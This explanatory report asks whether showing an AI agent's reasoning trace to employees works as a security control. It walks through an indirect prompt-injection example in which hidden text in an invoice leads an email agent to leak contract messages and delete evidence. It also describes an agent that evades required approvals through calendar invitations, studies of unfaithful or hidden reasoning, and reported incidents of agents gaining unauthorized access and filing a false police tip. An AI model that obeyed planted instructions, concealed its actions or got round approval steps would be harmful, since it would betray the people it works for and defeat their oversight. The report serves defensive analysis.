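# Does showing users an AI agent's reasoning trace work as an enterprise security control?

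## What would a visible reasoning trace have to do to count as a security control?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. Between steps, the model usually writes text to work out what to do next. This text is the reasoning trace, which researchers also call the chain of thought. Many agent products show users the trace, or a shortened version of it, while the agent runs.

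Displaying the reasoning trace lets users correct the agent early when it misunderstands a request, and makes long waits easier to bear. Some companies also count the display as protection. They expect the employee at the screen to notice and step in if an attacker hijacks the agent or the agent oversteps its limits on its own. Security specialists and auditors already have tests for security claims like this.

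### How an agent works through a task

For example, a manager might ask an AI agent to sort the morning's email, answer anything about scheduling, and leave the rest for the manager to handle. The agent has tools to list, open, move, and delete messages, and to send mail from the manager's account.

The model cannot do any of this alone, because it only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around the model does the rest, in a loop. The software sends the model the manager's request, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and then a tool call, which is a short structured instruction such as "open message 4". The software carries out the call, adds the result (here, the full text of message 4) to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. In message 4, a colleague asks to move a meeting. The model writes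 that this is a scheduling matter, calls the send tool with a reply, receives a confirmation and goes on to message 5. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle, in which the model plans, calls a tool, takes in the result, updates its memory and repeats until it reaches the goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools and leaves it discretion over which actions to take. The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people write "AI".

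Two features of the loop matter for security. First, the reasoning comes before the action, so a person reading along could in principle spot a harmful action before the agent takes it. Second, the manager's request and the text of message 4 both reach the model as words in one long record. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a stranger's email, but nothing in the loop guarantees that a model will do so.

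### Four records of one run

When the email agent finishes, it can leave up to four accounts of what happened. People often call all of them "the agent's reasoning" or "the logs", which hides large differences between them.

| Record | Who writes it | When it appears | What the email run might leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning trace | The agent's model | Before each action or answer | "Message 4 asks to move Thursday's meeting. Friday at ten is free, so I will offer that." |
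| Trace summary | Software, often another language model | During the run, slightly behind the trace | "Handling a scheduling request" |
| Action log | The surrounding software | As each tool call runs | 09:14:07, send message, recipient P. Osei, delivered |
| Self-report | The agent's model | At the end | "I sorted 31 messages and answered two about scheduling." |

The action log is the only one of the four in which no language model chooses the words. If the agent sent a message, the log has a line for it, whatever the model wrote about it. But the log doesn't record why the agent acted. A line showing that the agent forwarded a contract to an outside address looks the same whether the manager or a criminal asked for it. The trace may supply the reason, which is why people want to read it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute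 (AISI), describes the trace as the text an agent uses to plan its actions. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for whether the trace gives the real reason.

Summarizing a trace adds another step where information can be lost. "Handling a scheduling request" fairly describes the reply to message 4, but it would just as naturally describe a run in which the model also did something odd halfway through. The self-report has a different weakness, which is that the manager reads it only after every message has gone out.

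Researchers keep these records separate in their own tools. Li and colleagues' test platform stores reasoning traces and the agent's calls to other software as distinct items. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that an automated monitor (software that reviews an agent's work and flags suspicious runs) may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. A company that relies on "visible reasoning" should be equally exact about which record its employees see. A panel of one-line summaries gives them much less information than the full trace would.

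### Two ways for the email agent to do harm

Suppose message 9 is a supplier's invoice. Below it, in white text on a white background, someone has added an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the latest messages about a pending contract to an outside address and then delete the invoice. The manager would never see this instruction. When the agent opens the message, the software adds its full text to the record, and the model treats the planted instruction as part of its job. It forwards the contract messages and deletes the invoice, removing the evidence.

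This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the agent or the manager's password, only a way to put instructions into something the agent will read. Li and colleagues list web pages, documents and emails as the usual carriers, and one of their examples is a mail agent that follows instructions in a malicious email to steal data and then removes the traces. Hamin's (2026) draft taxonomy for NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. By those criteria, the invoice attack requires little of the attacker. The goal is a copy of some confidential mail, the only capability needed is sending the manager an email, and the attacker needs to know little beyond guessing that an agent will open it. Most existing defenses would also treat the forwarding as legitimate, because it comes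 from the manager's real account with the manager's permissions.

Misbehavior is harmful or unauthorized action by an agent that no outsider has hijacked. Suppose the company requires a person to approve every reply to a customer, but approvals are slow and the manager has told the agent to clear the inbox by noon. The agent finds that it can send customers text in calendar invitations, which skip the approval step, and it answers forty customers that way.

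NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for roughly this case, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the actions. The agencies therefore distinguish the two kinds of harm by who, if anyone, directed the agent. In the invoice case an outsider did, and in the calendar case nobody did.

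Injections and misbehavior both differ from ordinary mistakes, such as offering the colleague a Friday slot that is already full. Companies need to catch mistakes too, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists them among the things overseers may need to detect. But a reader would have to look for different evidence of each in the trace. An injection might show up as a sudden task unrelated to the manager's request. Misbehavior might show up as reasoning about how to get around a rule. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, presents reading traces for such intent as a real but imperfect opportunity, since some misbehavior will go unnoticed. A mistake may leave nothing suspicious at all, only a false statement about Friday that the reader has to check against the calendar. Someone who is good at spotting wrong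 dates may not be good at spotting a hijacking, so a test of one skill is weak evidence about the other.

### What makes something a control

NIST's glossary lists several definitions of *security control* from its publications. Most describe a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. The invoice attack damages confidentiality when the contract messages leave the company, and integrity when the agent deletes the invoice. A display meant to protect against that attack therefore fits the definition, at least in its purpose.

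Purpose alone is an easy test to meet, though. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) includes a step in which an assessor determines whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The third condition is the hardest to meet. A lock that is properly fitted and turns smoothly still fails it if burglars get in anyway.

Auditors divide the judgment similarly. GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026) is part of the manual that the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, and other auditors use to examine federal information systems. The manual separates design (could this control, alone or with others, address the risk?), implementation (does it exist, and has the organization put it into operation?) and operating effectiveness (does it in fact address the risk?). To judge operating effectiveness,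 auditors consider whether people applied the control at the relevant times, how consistently they did so, and who they were.

A trace panel on every employee's screen passes the implementation test on the day the company switches it on, and a screenshot can prove it. The other two tests are about people. GAO classes controls that people perform while interacting with an information system as "user controls", and a trace display can only be one of these. The control is the employee reading the panel and responding to it. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rulebook known as the Green Book, gives the close parallel of managers responding to incidents that a system log has flagged. A manager reading an ordinary trace panel has a harder task, because the panel shows everything without flagging any incidents.

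An auditor assessing the display as a security control would ask for evidence that employees read the traces on the runs that matter and act on what they read. A company that has never told anyone to read the traces would have trouble producing that evidence.

### Preventive and detective controls

The Green Book also sorts controls by timing. A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it occurs, while a detective control discovers the event afterward and leads to a timely correction. GAO adds that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how promptly the correction comes.

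For the email agent, a preventive control could be a rule in the mail software that blocks messages to unfamiliar outside addresses, whether or not the manager is at the desk. Displaying the trace doesn't block anything, so if the agent runs without pausing, the display is at most a detective control, and only if somebody notices the problem in time to do something useful about it.

The value of catching an agent's mistake after the fact depends on whether the action can be undone. If the agent files a message in the wrong folder, the manager can move it back next week with little loss. If it forwards contract messages to an outside address, the manager can't get them back and has to turn to lawyers. The trace does appear before the tool call, but the email may go out a second or two after the last line of reasoning, which gives even an attentive person little time to stop it.

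A system that lets the user stop an action can prevent harm. For example, it could hold every outgoing message until the manager clicks "approve", with the trace displayed beside the button. The hold is what prevents harm, and the trace helps only if it improves the manager's decision. The hold would still be a preventive control if the company showed the manager only the message's recipient and text. A stop button on a running agent gives partial prevention, since it can block only the steps the agent has not yet taken.

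The same logic applies to software monitors. AISI writes that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting concerning behavior and triggering automated safeguards or human review, and Taylor and colleagues describe using monitors to block an agent's actions before they cause harm. In both accounts, detection prevents harm by triggering something else that stops the agent.

GAO tells federal managers to consider preventive controls first, because of cost and effectiveness, and to add detective controls where a risk calls for both. Where a preventive control would be better but can't be put in place, managers should strengthen and speed up the detective ones. A company that can't restrict its email agent without making it useless is arguably in that position. By the same advice, it would need to give employees a stronger and faster way to detect problems than a scrolling reasoning trace.

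### The chain from trace to rescue

For the display to stop the invoice attack, four things have to happen in order. The trace has to contain some sign of the attack, in the form in which the manager sees it. The manager has to look. Having looked, the manager has to recognize the sign for what it is. And the manager has to act before the harm becomes permanent. As a formula:

P(harm stopped) = P(trace shows a sign) × P(user looks, given a sign) × P(user recognizes it, given a look) × P(user acts in time, given recognition)

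P is the probability of an event, or the share of harmful runs in which it happens. The left side includes only harm that the display stops. If the manager discovers the theft because the supplier phones about a missing invoice, that case is not counted.

Multiplying the four probabilities is exact even if the events are not independent, provided that each probability describes only the runs that got through all the earlier links. This condition is easy to break when the numbers come from different studies. For example, a recognition rate measured on volunteers who were told to search a trace for errors is probably too high for a manager glancing at the panel between meetings. The formula also needs separate numbers for injection, misbehavior and plain mistakes, because the probability at any of the four links could differ among them.

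In the email example, each link can fail. The model may forward the contract messages without writing anything about why, or the summary may reduce it all to "Processing invoice". The manager may be in a meeting, since people often use email agents because they are busy. Li and colleagues argue that delegation changes the user's question from whether something is safe to whether the job is done. A user asking the second question has little reason to open the trace. The second factor includes the phrase "given a sign", but a sign buried in a long trace can do little to make users look, because they can't see it until they do.

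Users fail to recognize a theft when the agent's action seems plausible. Sending contract papers to an address that looks like an accounting department's is a normal task for an assistant. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking, makes recognition even less likely. The user also has to act in time. A manager who understands what happened thirty seconds after the email went out has detected the theft too late to stop it.

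No factor can be greater than one, so the product can never exceed its smallest factor. If users look at one trace in ten, the display stops at most one harmful run in ten, no matter how much the trace reveals or how skilled the user is. Doubling any one factor doubles the product, but only a low factor has room to double. A developer who makes an already revealing trace nearly perfect gains a few percent, and almost nothing if hardly anyone reads it.

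### Measuring how well anyone detects

The formula covers only harmful runs. Most runs of an email agent are harmless, and a detector, whether human or software, must also avoid flagging those. Four measures cover both kinds of run.

The detection rate is the share of real problems that the detector flags. For the user display, it is the product of the probabilities of the first three links, which are that the sign is there, the user looks, and the user recognizes it. The fourth link, the response, determines whether a detected problem is stopped. An automated monitor depends on a similar chain, except that software reads the trace instead of the user. A person or another system must still respond to the flag.

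The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that the detector flags. A detection rate means little without it, because a manager who halted every run would have a perfect detection rate but get no work from the agent.

The base rate is the share of all runs that contain a real problem, and it depends more on the company's situation than on the detector. A mail agent that reads messages from strangers will have a higher base rate of injection than one that reads only internal mail.

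Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain a real problem. (GAO uses the same word for how exact a control is, which is a different idea.) It follows from the other three:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all runs that are harmful and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged by mistake. When real attacks are rare, 1 − base rate is close to one, so even a small false-alarm rate applies to nearly all runs. False flags can then far outnumber true ones, even if the detector is good by ordinary standards. Precision matters to the people who review the alarms because it determines how often they find a real problem. A manager who has stopped the agent twenty times over normal invoices will probably let the next flagged invoice through.

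## What do agent products show their users, and who asks them to?

An employee can only catch a problem that the product shows. As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers the full reasoning traces of their leading models. Customers can request a summary of the trace, but by default their software receives no readable reasoning. Full traces come mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

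The model's developer decides what its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model) returns, and whoever builds the agent product decides how much of that to show employees. A company building on someone else's API can't show its users more than the API returns.

### What the model developers return

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers models from November 2026, lists three display settings, none of which returns the raw trace. The default on current models returns an empty field where the reasoning would be. A second setting returns a summary, and a third, still in beta, returns only short progress notes.

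A separate model writes the summary, which appears while the agent works. The agent's own model never receives it. Anthropic says that the summary preserves the "key ideas". That suits a programmer who wants to follow the agent's approach, but a passing remark about a planted instruction may not count as a key idea. Anthropic also provides some passages of reasoning only in encrypted form, for safety reasons.

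The progress notes are closer to a series of self-reports than to a reasoning trace. The model writes them between tool calls to tell the person watching what it just found and what it will do next, and Anthropic then shortens each one to a sentence or two. The model can skip any of them, and Anthropic warns that its models write fewer in long chains of tool calls. A user may therefore have less information at each step of a long run than of a short one.

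Anthropic's policy on showing its models' reasoning has tightened in under two years. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning. Claude 4 introduced summaries a few months later, though at first only about one thought process in twenty was long enough to need one. Customers with a rare need for the full output could ask the sales team, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the documentation from that period. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, from 2026, describes a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that returns no reasoning text unless the customer requests a summary. A company that approved an agent in early 2025 because employees could read its whole trace would not get the same record from a current Claude model.

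OpenAI's developer documentation from November 2026, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a similar policy. OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning, and it includes a summary only if the developer's software requests one. In OpenAI's sample, the model answers a question about the capital of France, and the summary begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question". Because the summary is in the first person, readers could easily mistake a summarizer's text for the model's own.

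In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, customers also complained that the o3 model often returned no summary at all. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, said this was expected under some conditions, particularly when a request included tools. Agents depend on tools, so their requests were especially likely to be affected. OpenAI had already improved the summaries for its GPT-5 models by then, so the problem may well be resolved.

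Both companies send customers the full reasoning in encrypted form, at least in some configurations, because the model needs it back to continue a task. The customer's software stores the encrypted text and returns it with the next request. A customer can therefore have its agent's full reasoning on its own servers but be unable to read it.

Google also chose summaries, adding "thought summaries" to its Gemini API in 2025. Microsoft offers reasoning summaries to customers who run OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. A company that buys a model through a different cloud provider therefore won't necessarily get a fuller trace.

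The main exception is open-weight models. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers' practices in March 2025 and found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek returned its model's reasoning through its API, while OpenAI's API kept reasoning entirely hidden. DeepSeek's website also displayed long, apparently raw traces. After DeepSeek's release, OpenAI began showing more reasoning in ChatGPT, and competition seems to have prompted the change.

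Whoever runs an open-weight model controls whether users see its reasoning. Cerebras, a company that hosts such models for others, lets developers choose whether to receive the reasoning from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss or hide it. Developers who receive it don't necessarily show it to employees. In its August 2025 guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI offers the raw trace for analysis and safety research but tells developers not to show it to end users.

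### What the employee sees and what the company can log

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and work in a user's connected accounts, showed users more of its work than it showed their company's administrators. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalog of agent products, describes an "activity view" in which users could follow the agent's reasoning and actions. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, stated that the compliance logs would include conversations involving the agent, but not its individual actions or chain of thought. If the agent did something unexpected while the employee was away, the security team could not have reconstructed it from those logs. OpenAI has since replaced the product with ChatGPT Work.

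OpenAI gives administrators much more for its workspace agents, which teams share and can run on a schedule or from the chat program Slack. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of April 29, the logs cover the start and end of each run, messages the agent wrote, requests to connected apps, and changes to the agent's memory. The company also promises administrators "traces for every run of every agent". A buyer should ask OpenAI what "traces" means, because the logged events it lists don't include reasoning text, and engineers often use the word for a record of actions.

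These logs arrive too late to stop a fast-moving agent. OpenAI writes them in batches covering roughly ten minutes and aims to get 99% of events into the log within half an hour. The same document describes a stronger protection. Actions that change something, such as sending a message, need human approval by default, although the agent's builder can alter this.

Employees normally see only their own conversations, but authorized security staff can use the logs to collect records from the whole workspace, including scheduled runs that nobody watched. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, from mid-2026 or later, this access includes chats that employees have locked with a PIN. Only a workspace owner can grant permission to read the messages. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to keep downloading them.

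It is hard to find out how typical this is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, 13 of them business workflow products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. It is based on public information and correspondence with developers, not on testing. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries about safety. Every developer had four weeks to correct the record, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

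Published work on agents describes what agents do more fully than who is responsible for it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviews 63 public items, including research papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and finds monitoring or traces clearly described in 37 and partly described in another 23. But a record that an agent called a tool doesn't show who authorized the call or whether anyone checked the result.

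### The case for showing the trace

The best argument for display is that the manager who assigned the task knows what it was for, including much that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security, contains a good example, although OpenAI uses it to argue for something else. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount might both be within the permitted limits, but nobody asked the agent to sign a contract, and the manager would see that immediately.

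Proponents also value early correction. In its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI told users they could "interrupt at any point to clarify your instructions, steer it toward desired outcomes". ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT* describes the agent narrating its activities so that users know what it is doing. I find this argument convincing when the agent has misunderstood its instructions. If it starts sorting the wrong folder, a manager who notices in the first minute saves half an hour of work. The argument is less convincing for the invoice attack, where a single email does the damage.

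Even so, OpenAI asked users to help guard against attacks. On the June 2026 help page, OpenAI warned about prompt injection, listed its own safeguards, and told users that monitoring the agent remained important and that they should stop a task immediately if something seemed suspicious. Tasks usually took 5 to 30 minutes, and users could set them to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. People schedule tasks to avoid doing the work themselves, so few will watch them run.

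The third argument is about accountability. Chen and colleagues argue that a visible trace lets people locate the error behind a bad outcome and hold developers responsible for fixing it. They also worry that hiding reasoning completely teaches users to stop caring about it. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue more broadly that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They wrote in November, after a summer in which agents had misbehaved without prompt injection. OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorized access to systems at the AI hosting company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic agent had submitted a false tip to a real police department.

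For accountability, however, a company mostly needs a record that an investigator can read afterward. It therefore has good reason to keep traces but much less reason to show them to employees in real time.

### Reasons for withholding it

Developers' most obvious worry is that a competitor will copy their model through "distillation", which means training its own model on the output of a stronger one. Reasoning traces are especially useful for this. Chen and colleagues cite s1-32B, a model trained on just 1,000 questions with selected reasoning traces. With an added technique for controlling how long it reasoned, it beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. OpenAI's API discards stored reasoning when a customer switches to another model family or organization in the middle of a conversation, which OpenAI describes as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic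 says that its summaries prevent misuse, and some of its models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke sees nothing necessarily wrong with OpenAI keeping its reasoning traces secret. He objects to the company promoting a newer API as faster and more flexible when, in his view, it exists largely to work around that secrecy.

Traces can also expose confidential information. OpenAI warns gpt-oss developers that a raw trace may contain harmful content or reveal information the developer meant to keep private, such as rules in the model's instructions. An email agent's trace could also quote a salary letter or a medical note. This matters little if only the mailbox's owner reads the trace, but much more once the company copies every trace into a log that security staff and outside contractors can search. OpenAI advises companies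 to minimize or redact sensitive content in their agent records.

Detailed traces can also give attackers useful feedback about how a model responds to them.

There are also more mundane reasons to hide reasoning. Skipping the summary lets the answer start appearing sooner, though Anthropic charges for the full reasoning either way. Chen and colleagues add that raw traces may digress, switch languages, or give non-experts false confidence in a flawed answer. Later experiments have tested the effect on confidence directly.

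Restricting the reasoning trace to prevent copying serves the developer rather than the customer. A bank investigating its own agent isn't trying to train a rival model, but it gets the same restricted view as a company that is.

Chen and colleagues propose tiered access to reasoning traces. Academic researchers would get full raw traces, with ethics review for sensitive topics and a ban on redistribution. Businesses would get restricted access under paid licenses, with outside audits, hidden marks in the text to trace leaks, and fines of up to 200% of the license fee for violations. The general public would get a short step-by-step account, with a prominent warning that it might be wrong and an option to see more detail.

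The proposal is useful mainly because it separates who may read a trace from whether the trace should exist. But its tiers seem wrong for enterprise security. The most important difference is inside the company, between the employee who needs to know whether the task is going well and the investigator who needs to know exactly what happened. An incident responder arguably has at least as strong a claim to the raw trace as an academic does. Anthropic's 2025 offer to provide full output through its sales team was an informal step in that direction.

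### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to show users an agent's reasoning. Articles 12 and 14, on record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, so they usually won't cover an ordinary email assistant. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied most of these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and credit. A company should confirm which date now applies to its system.

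Two other widely used texts are voluntary for most companies. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, included "Excessive Agency" in its 2025 list of the top risks for applications built on language models. NIST's general catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, predates today's agents but describes what a useful log should contain. NIST also has a newer agent standards initiative, which OpenAI lists among efforts to extend existing frameworks.

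| Text | Visible reasoning? | Logs? | A person able to intervene? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, but overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly | Yes, recorded automatically | Yes, including a way to stop the system |
| OWASP, "Excessive Agency" (2025) | No | Yes, to limit the damage | Yes, by approving high-impact actions beforehand |
| NIST SP 800-53 | No | Yes: what happened, when, where, from what source, with what result, and who was involved | Through separate controls on incident response |
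| OpenAI's guide (August 2026) | No | Yes, including who started the task, each action and its destination, and any approvals | Yes, by approving sensitive actions, stopping agents and revoking their access |

None of the rows requires a company to show employees the agent's reasoning. A company that displayed a perfect trace would still fail nearly all of them if it kept no logs and had no way to stop the agent.

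The EU's oversight article leaves some room for a trace display. It calls for suitable interface tools, and a readable trace might help an overseer interpret the system's output. But the article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Showing a trace to an untrained employee would do little to meet those requirements.

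Organizations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but OpenAI deletes its compliance logs after 30 days. A company that didn't copy the logs elsewhere would lose most of the required record.

For approvals, OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it touches and the destination. The reasoning trace is not on that list.

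## Does the trace reveal an injection or other misbehavior?

Reasoning traces sometimes reveal an injection or other misbehavior, but less reliably as models improve. They have exposed long, complicated misbehavior, including the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026. They are less likely to reveal a short harmful act, such as forwarding one email, because a capable model can do that without first writing anything about it. It is still unclear how often a hijacked agent's trace reveals the hijacking. The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition on injections that stay hidden from the user, but did not score the traces.

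### Planting a hint

A user reads a trace to learn why the agent acted. Researchers can't simply look up the true reason inside the model, so they test faithfulness by supplying a reason themselves and checking whether it appears in the trace.

For example, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice chemistry question, and it picks B. They then ask the same question in a fresh conversation, adding a hint that the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the hint probably changed its answer. A faithful trace would mention the hint, while an unfaithful one might give a neat chemical argument for C and leave the hint out.

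Repeating this over many questions gives a mention rate:

mention rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the trace mentions the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

If a hint changes 200 answers and the model mentions it in 50 of those traces, the mention rate is 25%. Questions where the model kept its original answer don't count, because there is no sign that the hint mattered. Models also change some answers at random between attempts, so a careful experiment has to account for changes that the hint didn't cause.

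Early results showed that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

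Those models had little or no special training in reasoning at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the exercise with models that had such training. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so about 39% of the time, so a reader would have missed the hint's influence in most cases. Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents.

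Newer tests address a more practical question, whether a reader could work out from the trace what the model did. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI announced in December 2025 in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, introduced a set of them. Some plant an influence, as the hint experiments do. Others check whether the trace reveals the steps needed to solve a task, or a property of the outcome. Leading models at the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer traces usually revealed more.

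*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports six of these tests on 12 models. In one, the model answers hard science questions with hints attached. In another, it gives advice with access to stored information about the user that could sway its recommendation. A separate model then reads the trace, without seeing the final answer, and predicts what the first model did. This is closer to an overseer's job than counting how often traces mention the hint, because a trace that never names the hint may still contain an argument so strained that a reader suspects one.

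Hint tests resemble injections because in both cases outside text changes what the model does. But a hint suggests an answer, while an injection tells an agent to take an action, usually in a document the agent opens during a task. A model might be more likely to mention an explicit order than a subtle hint, or it might carry out the order as routine work without mentioning it. We can't tell from the hint results which is more common.

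### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so it can solve longer problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. If a model can't multiply two long numbers without its trace, the partial products have to appear there in some form. The same applies to a complicated harmful plan. An agent that has to get past several access restrictions will probably need to record what it tried, what failed and what to try next, and a reader can find those notes.

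Forwarding the contract messages requires very little reasoning. The email agent only has to find the messages and call the send tool with an address, and the planted instruction already describes the messages and supplies the address. The model may still write a line of reasoning, but it could send the email without one. The trace can therefore omit the forwarding even if the model isn't trying to hide it.

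Researchers estimate how much a model can do without written reasoning by testing it on tasks rated by how long a person would need. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time when the task length is roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The uncertainty is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly everything in the test set. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

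AISI's tests suggest the same. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI tested could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

These figures come from mathematics and reasoning puzzles, and office work may be different. But a person can forward an email in under a minute, so models could probably carry out the invoice attack without written reasoning well before GPT-6 Astra.

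The Hugging Face breach was a much larger operation involving many of OpenAI's agents. Gizmodo describes traces as essential to the outside researchers who uncovered what happened, and quotes one as saying that a lack of traces "would have greatly undermined our investigation". This is the best evidence for traces as a security record, but the readers were specialists reconstructing the incident afterward, and no outsider had hijacked the agents.

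The calendar case probably falls between the two. To answer customers without approval, the email agent first has to discover that text in a calendar invitation skips the approval step. A model that has to work this out may well write it down, but a stronger model might see the workaround immediately and use it without writing it down.

Even when written reasoning helps a model, the model may settle on an answer before the text states it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of a trace, they estimated from the model's internal state whether it had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The estimate and the text matched on only 61.9% of steps.

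In 58% of the mismatches the researchers detected, the model's internal answer had already stabilized while the trace still appeared to deliberate. Replacing the text of those steps barely changed the model's accuracy. They also found that the trace tended to match the internal answer less well where written reasoning improved accuracy most. This complicates the argument from necessity, because a trace can be useful to the model and still be wrong about when the model reached its answer.

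The models in this experiment are small by current standards, and none was acting as an agent. The measure also concerns timing, so a trace that lags may still end up containing everything a reader needs. But the delay could matter to a manager who can stop the agent, because an agent that still appears to be weighing whether to send an email may in effect have already chosen to send it.

### Three traces of the same theft

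The invoice attack could leave very different traces even though the agent forwards the contract messages to the outside address and deletes the invoice each time.

| What the model does in its trace | What the manager might see | What the trace gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names the planted instruction | "The invoice includes a note asking AI assistants to forward the contract messages. I'll do that before moving on." | The action, and the fact that the request came from the invoice |
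| Presents the instruction as part of the manager's task | "To finish processing this invoice, I need to send the contract messages to the accounts address." | The action, but not who asked for it |
| Writes nothing about it | "Message 9 is an invoice. Next, message 10." | Nothing |

Showing the trace is most likely to reveal an injection when the model mentions the injected instruction in it. A manager who knows that an invoice shouldn't contain instructions for the agent could recognize the attack from that one line, provided the line isn't lost when the trace is summarized.

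If the trace presents the planted instruction as part of the task, it may still accurately report the model's reasoning, because the model may have treated the instruction as the manager's. The trace would mislead the manager because the model was wrong about the source of the instruction, so making traces more faithful would not fix the problem. To catch the attack, the manager would have to remember that the original request covered only sorting and scheduling, and notice that neither required sending contract papers anywhere.

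If the model writes nothing, reading the trace carefully doesn't help, and only the action log would show the forwarding and the deletion.

There are no good figures for how often each of the three kinds of trace occurs. The hint experiments suggest that silence about an outside influence can be common, but they tested answers to questions, not agents' actions. Traces that mention the planted instruction may also come disproportionately from runs in which the model recognizes the attack and refuses. Those runs make the display look informative even though there is no harm for the manager to stop. A useful study would count the three kinds of trace only among runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, with separate counts for raw traces and summaries.

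### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's competition is the large experiment closest to this question. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The 41 scenarios covered agents that use office and household tools, write code, or operate a computer screen.

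One scenario is similar to the invoice attack. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and one of the messages is a fake marketing email containing instructions for the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets an ordinary summary and has no reason to look for the missing message.

In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's visible response, mainly on whether it concealed the attack. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the first check, so the total number of successes includes some attacks that were not scored for concealment.

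Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and some attacks worked against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, attacks succeeded more often against agents using tools such as email (4.8%) than against agents operating a screen (3.1%) or writing code (2.5%).

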